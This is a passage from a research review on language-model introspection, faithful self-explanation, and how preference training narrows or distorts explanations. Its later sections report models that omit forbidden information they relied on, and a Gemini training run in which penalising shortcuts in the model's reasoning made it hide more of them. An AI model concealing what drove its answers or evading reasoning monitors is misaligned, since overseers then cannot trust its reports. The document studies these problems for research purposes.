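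Plunkett and colleagues left open whether the models in their experiment with random weights were introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) credits the experiment with strong controls against guessing from the input, but notes that the models' reports may come from stored knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens.

A more direct test is to change the internal state and see whether the model's report changes to match. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to report internal signals such as one neuron's activation. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2 and the model reports 2. If the researchers replace the activation with 5 while the model is running, a grounded report should change to 5.

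After ordinary training, the models' reports were accurate on normal text but often failed this test. For signals in late layers, they generally did no better than chance at following the replaced values, except near the end of the text. The models had apparently learned to estimate the signal from other information that usually goes with it. Training them on replaced values as well fixed most of the problem and improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they still couldn't report neurons or layers they hadn't been trained on.

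Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for grounding in a model with random preferences. They trained Qwen3-32B only on choices and tested it at different stages. The model's behavior became consistent well before the model could describe it. Early in training, its learned weights already correlated with the intended ones at .82, but its reports correlated with the learned weights at only .25. Later in training, these correlations were .92 and .83.

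They then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with only one model in each pair giving accurate reports. For each model, they estimated which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. This suggests the accurate reporters tended to use the same stored preferences for both tasks. As a check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

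The similarity scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method can't classify a single model with confidence. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low similarity score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right answer through an unrelated process. Its report would still be true, so it shouldn't lose points for accuracy. Grounding matters more when someone wants to trust reports that nobody can check, because an ungrounded report could stay the same after the model's preferences changed.

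*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires two more things of an introspective report. The model must not infer its state from text it has already written, and the report must come from an internal representation of that state rather than from translating the state directly into words. These conditions help us decide whether to call a report introspection, but an explanation can fail both and still be correct.

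### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

If a model has privileged access to its own workings, it should be able to explain them better than an equally well-trained outsider. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. A language model judged how similar each description was to a reference. The researchers also used the simulation method from the section on neurons to test how well each description predicted when the feature would be active. They repeated this predictive test on whole activations, a kind of input that the models had not seen in training. All scores are out of 100.

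| Source of descriptions | Similarity to reference | Prediction, features | Prediction, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| The references | 100 | 43.3 | – |

Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions lost almost a quarter of the marks for similarity to the references, but they predicted activity slightly better than the references did. A grader who treated the references as the only right answers would have penalised descriptions that were at least as useful.

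On whole activations, Llama 3.1 8B did much better than Qwen and the larger 70B Llama model. But the closely related Llama 3 8B did almost as well, so the advantage may come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model. The explainers received the activations directly, and models with a different internal format needed a conversion step. When the researchers improved this step for the 70B model, its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8.

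Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access when they trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own and each other's behaviour. Both learned from the same data, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Given the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, the evidence is mixed.

Some apparent successes have a simpler explanation. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier matched or beat the model even though it used only the representations of the input words before any layer had processed them, so the model could have succeeded without access to its later activations. Similar classifiers matched the models in an experiment on conflicts between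 a model's knowledge and its prompt. This objection doesn't apply to Macbeth's preferences, because nobody can infer random weights from a prompt that describes two flats.

### Five abilities, scored separately

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered parts of eight open models while they were running and asked the models about the change. Ferrara knew exactly what had changed, so there was a right answer. Ferrara argues that one number can't represent everything a model might report, and distinguishes five abilities.

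| Ability | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Did anything change? | Telling real changes from runs with no change |
| Confidence | How sure are you? | Whether confidence goes with being right |
| Localization | Where was the change? | Accuracy compared with chance |
| Characterization | What kind of thing changed? | Choice of the right category |
| Reconstruction | What did the change remove? | Exact match, right category and similarity of meaning |

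Ferrara warns that similarity measures give a model "credit for sounding right" when it paraphrases the topic. For example, a model that loses information about Paris might answer that something about European cities is missing, which could get a high similarity score even if the model had only guessed from the prompt. Ferrara plans to have people check a sample of the reconstruction answers. The reconstruction test has not yet produced results.

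The detection score compares a model's answers on altered and unaltered runs, so a model that always says "yes" gets no credit. The overall AUC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained for this task scored almost 1, so the test could detect success. In one Qwen model, the yes/no answer never changed, but its stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.647. A single score for self-reports could have hidden this difference between the model's answers and its stated confidence.

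### Other reasons besides the known one

A narrow question, such as "How heavily did you weigh ceiling height?", is easy to grade when the answer is known. The broader question "Why did you choose flat B?" has several correct answers. In the example, B's higher ceilings put it 24 points ahead, and its smaller floor area added another 16. Either difference would have been enough without the other, so the choice is overdetermined. A grader whose answer key listed only the ceilings would mark a true explanation about floor area wrong. Plunkett and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for all five weights at once.

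Karvonen and colleagues had trouble grading open-ended explanations directly. Some named a cause that was close to the one the researchers had tested but not the same. Untrained models often wrote longer explanations with more guesses, which can inflate a score based on how many known causes an explanation mentions. The researchers therefore kept only cases with a single clear trigger and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. The trained models did better on this measure, but the same automated process had produced both the training examples and the answer key. Keeping only single-trigger cases also leaves out behaviour with several causes.

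Finding one cause of a model's choice doesn't rule out another that the model mentions. In another of their examples, a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first. In its reasoning, it said the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Position clearly mattered, and the model didn't mention it, but fame may have mattered too. To find out, the researchers could put an obscure show first and see whether the model picks it just as often.

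Tests with planted hints can have a similar flaw. Karvonen and colleagues asked models to judge people's behaviour in posts where the user had also given an opinion. They counted an explanation that attributed the verdict to the user's opinion as correct only if removing that opinion changed the verdict. The larger trained model also attributed its verdict to the opinion in 31% of the cases where removing it made little difference. Some of these explanations may be false, but in other cases the opinion and the model's own judgement may each have been sufficient, like Marta's low income and her default. One way to check is to rewrite the post so that the model reaches the opposite verdict without the user's opinion, then add the opinion back. If the original verdict returns, the opinion can be enough to produce it.

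## Explanations trained on human preferences

Karvonen and colleagues used the results of experiments to train models to explain themselves. Developers more often train language models on people's choices between responses, which also shapes the explanations the models give. People usually can't see what produced a model's answer, so their choices may reward plausible explanations rather than faithful ones. Even when two explanations are both true, training can make a model almost stop giving the less popular one.

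### How choices become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices.
3. The language model learns to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point.

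Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula. If responses A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

chance that an annotator prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a larger gap predicts a more one-sided split. If annotators prefer A with probability *p*, the gap between the scores is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The third step maximises the average, over the responses *y* that the model writes, of

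*r*(*y*) − β × ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)),

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model now gives to *y*, π₀(*y*) is the probability it gave at the start, and β is the weight of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains on the choices without a separate reward model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that the two methods have the same optimal policy, meaning the same ideal set of probabilities for the model to end up with.

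### From a 70% preference to 99.98% of explanations

Suppose Marta's bank trains a language model to explain its loan refusals. Her low income and her recent default were each enough for a refusal, so "your income was too low" and "you recently defaulted" are equally correct. Annotators prefer the explanation about income 70% of the time because it is more familiar. The gap in reward between the two explanations is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

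Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either explanation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one explanation to the other can't improve the total, so *r*(*y*) − β × ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) is the same for both. The logarithm of the odds between them is therefore the difference in *r* divided by β, which is 0.85 / 0.1, or about 8.5. The odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. The model mentions income 99.98% of the time, and people like Marta almost never hear that their default would also have to be dealt with.

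| Annotators who prefer the familiar explanation | Reward gap | Odds with β = 1 | Odds with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |

According to Slocum and colleagues, β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51% preference leads to odds of about 55 to 1. With no penalty (β = 0), the optimal policy always gives the highest-reward response, however small its lead. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse.

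None of these formulas contains a term for truth. With β at 0.1, if annotators preferred a familiar false explanation to a true one 55% of the time, the trained model would produce the false one about seven times as often as the true one.

A 70% preference may also be weaker than it looks. If 40% of annotators always chose the explanation about income and the rest chose at random between the two, the income explanation would get 70% of the choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often give answers without having a real preference. In ratings of how harmful prompts were, leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

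The odds of 4,800 to 1 are only calculated, and a real training run may stop well short of the optimum or use a reward model that misjudges the gap. But there is evidence of narrowing in other kinds of text. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept reusing the same name, gender and family relationship. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work that traces such repetition to annotators' liking for familiar content. It also cites a finding that, for 40% to 79% of the questions in one benchmark, a model's repeated answers all had the same meaning after preference training. That is a loss only if a question has several right answers.

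### Preferred explanations and better decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the explanations people prefer also help them make better decisions. Volunteers read short social media posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half were real Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, and half were AI rewrites of them. Each explanation listed two to six hints that began with "Look for", but did not say whether a person or an AI had written the post.

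The researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations from 1,819 people, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to them, and used it to train Qwen 3.6 27B. In 550 new comparisons, people preferred the trained model's explanations to those of commercial models without this training 62.2% of the time.

The choices contained little information about which hints were useful. When one explanation of an AI-generated post pointed towards AI and the other towards a human author, people preferred the one pointing towards AI only 50.8% of the time. They had a clearer preference for length, choosing the longer explanation 58.7% of the time when it had more than 50 extra words, but only between 49.7% and 52.7% of the time when the difference was smaller. The study didn't measure familiarity.

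Shu and colleagues' alternative, HD-RL, rewards explanations for leading people to the right decision. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from people who had read a post and some hints, and used them to train a simulator that predicts what people will decide. They then rewarded the language model with the logarithm of the predicted chance of a correct decision. A predicted chance of 64% gives a reward of −0.45, compared with −0.69 for 50%.

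In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. The table shows estimates of their accuracy, adjusted for differences between people and posts.

| Explanations shown | Human-written posts | AI-generated posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| From the untrained model | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
| From the untrained model, given examples of helpful and misleading hints | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
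| Trained on people's preferences | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained to reach the right verdict itself | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| Trained on decisions by a language model posing as a person | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
| Trained on people's decisions (HD-RL) | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |

Preference training did little to improve accuracy, and people who read its explanations still got most AI-generated posts wrong. One reason is that the explanations usually pointed towards a human author, whether a person or an AI had written the post. Fewer than 40% of its explanations for AI-generated posts pointed towards AI, compared with 81.4% for HD-RL.

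Hints that point towards a human author and hints that point towards AI can both be accurate. One AI-generated post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint to look for informal, emotional language describes this phrase correctly, and so does a hint to look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts. But readers are likely to take the first as a sign of a human author and the second as a sign of AI. In the early data, people correctly identified 65.3% of AI-generated posts when the hints pointed towards AI and 37.3% when they pointed towards a human.

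HD-RL's result is good evidence that the explanations people prefer can differ from the ones that are useful to them. But better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system illustrates. Readers who only want the right answer might do better to ask for a verdict, since the model trained to reach the right verdict itself was correct 85.6% of the time.

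The simulator predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with HD-RL's explanations, but they were right 63.7% of the time before adjustment. Some of the apparent improvement during training therefore came from raising the simulator's predictions without making people more accurate. The comparison between methods is also weakened because the website did not run all the conditions at the same time.

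HD-RL also helped people with a second task, guessing a US politician's party from a speech. They were right 61.7% of the time with HD-RL's explanations, 51.2% with an untrained model's explanations, and 50.7% with no explanation. This experiment did not include explanations trained on human preferences.

### Explanations that hide how the model got its answer

Preference training can also favour an explanation that leaves out the deciding factor. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B two tasks in which the prompt contained something the model was not supposed to use. The first was to solve a maths problem without consulting a solution in the prompt. The second was to fill a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun without relying on stereotypes about a profession.

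The reward models, which other researchers had trained on preference data, received only the prompt and the response. On the maths task, the reward model that the researchers examined gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the forbidden solution, and lower scores to correct answers that mentioned using it. Marking down a response for breaking the rule is reasonable, but the reward model could detect the violation only when the response stated it.

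Choosing responses by their reward was enough to make them less likely to acknowledge using a solution included in the prompt. When the researchers generated 16 responses to each maths problem and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share that acknowledged using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of the rise in accuracy may have come from selecting responses with better mathematics. But accuracy was still 15 points higher with the solution in the prompt than without it, so the model was relying on the solution far more often than its responses acknowledged.

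Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model information about what had caused the answer. They asked the model that gave the answer the same question again, replacing the solution with an unrelated one or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". If the answer changed, they added a confession to the original response before the reward model scored it. In a stricter version, they added the confession only if the original answer was correct or stereotypical and the new one was not.

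They used the resulting scores to train the model with DPO. The table shows how often its explanations were unfaithful, meaning that the correct or stereotypical answer depended on the forbidden information and the explanation omitted this dependence.

| Reward model | Added information | Maths | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Smaller | None | 25.7% | 13.2% |
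| Smaller | Confession after any change | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| Smaller | Stricter version | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| Larger | None | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Larger | Confession after any change | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Larger | Stricter version | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The causal information clearly helped with pronouns, but the results for maths were mixed. When the researchers instead took a majority vote over 16 responses, ordinary preference training raised the maths figure from 27.2% to about 34%, and with the causal information added, it was between 31.6% and 35.2%. An explanation can stop being unfaithful either because the model admits using the forbidden information or because it stops using it, and both seem to have happened with pronouns.

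The check can miss a cause when there is more than one, as in Marta's refusal. If the model copied the solution but would have solved the problem without it, removing the solution doesn't change the answer, so nobody adds a confession.

Google described a related accident in a safety report that accompanied *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

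### The case for human judgement

A faithful explanation is of little use if nobody understands it. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) argue that explanations should be connected narratives rather than lists of features. They draw on linguistics research, including evidence that breaks in a text's continuity slow readers and force them to make more inferences.

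Their example is an applicant whom a model rates a good credit risk. A list gives the SHAP value of each feature, with positive values pointing towards bad risk. The values are +0.13 for the amount of credit, −0.12 for age, and smaller negative values for housing, purpose and sex. In the narrative version, the amount counted against the applicant but the other factors outweighed it. This version is easier to follow and also correct, because the other values add up to −0.22.

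However, the narrative also says that the model "starts by looking at" the amount of credit. SHAP values don't support this, because they average over every order in which the features could be added. The story form makes the explanation easier to understand but also gives a false impression of the model's process. Someone who preferred the narrative might be responding to its clarity or to that false impression.

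Familiarity can also make an explanation more helpful. If 70% of annotators prefer the explanation about income because they understand it better, their choices are useful evidence about clarity. But the optimal policy then gives that explanation to nearly everyone, including the people who would have understood the other one better. Which explanation helps more also depends on what a person already knows and wants to find out, and a single average preference can't represent that.

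Preference isn't a dependable measure of understanding either. Shu and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the decision aid that helped people most got the worst ratings. Human judgement therefore seems most useful for choosing the clearest of several explanations that have already passed a test of accuracy.

### Which remedies work?

Ferreira and colleagues' results lend some experimental support to judging truth before preference, as does *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models to explain why a reward model scores one response above another. A candidate explanation might be that the reward model gives higher scores to responses with step-by-step instructions. To test it, the researchers add such instructions to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove them from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The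 language models are then trained with DPO, as before, but the examples are labeled by these tests instead of by an annotator's preference. Explanations that pass both tests are labeled "preferred", and plausible ones that fail are labeled "rejected".

Before this training, 25% to 40% of the explanations passed both tests, depending on the models used. Afterwards, 38% to 48% passed, and the rate rose for all nine combinations of explainer and reward model. The evaluation used the same kind of test as the training, so it doesn't rule out weaknesses in the test itself, such as rewrites that change more than they should.

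Rewarding decision accuracy has the strongest evidence for improving decisions, because Shu and colleagues tested it with people on two tasks. How complete it makes explanations would depend on the decision. For example, an explanation that mentioned only income would do badly if the reward depended on Marta getting the loan, but not if it depended on an officer's check of bank policy.

Hiding the expected answer from annotators is plausible but has less support. Shu and colleagues left the verdict out of their explanations because people tend to move towards an answer they have seen. They did not test a version that included the verdict, so their results don't show whether leaving it out helped. The hints still influenced readers strongly. Hiding the answer also can't remove annotators' own expectations.

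Researchers can target a bias more directly once they know what it is. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes retraining reward models on extra pairs in which the response with an unwanted feature is always the worse one. This reduced the models' average miscalibration by 6.9%. The same method could discourage padding in explanations, but it would be harder to apply to familiarity because familiarity is sometimes a real advantage.

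Keeping several accounts requires changing the training objective. Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and another, with weight α, that rewards variety. In the example with equal starting odds, the odds between the two explanations become (7/3) to the power 1/α. With α at 1, the model gives the explanations in the same 7 to 3 ratio in which annotators chose them, and with α at 0.2 the odds are about 69 to 1.

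In experiments, this method produced more varied text with less loss of quality than the usual approach of making the model's word choices more random. It also improved results on difficult maths problems when the model had several attempts, which suggests that preserving different approaches can be useful. But quality fell when α was too high. The researchers also didn't test the method on explanations of a model's behaviour. It doesn't distinguish true accounts from false ones, so with α at 1, a false explanation that 55% of annotators preferred would appear 55% of the time.

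Varied responses also don't guarantee that any one person gets a complete explanation. With a 7 to 3 split, most applicants in Marta's position would hear only about income and the rest only about the default, so none would learn that both have to change. *RewardExplainer* comes closer to a solution by grouping all the explanations that pass both tests into a single preferred answer. This training doesn't reward a model for dropping one true account in favour of another, but more than half of the trained model's explanations still failed at least one test.
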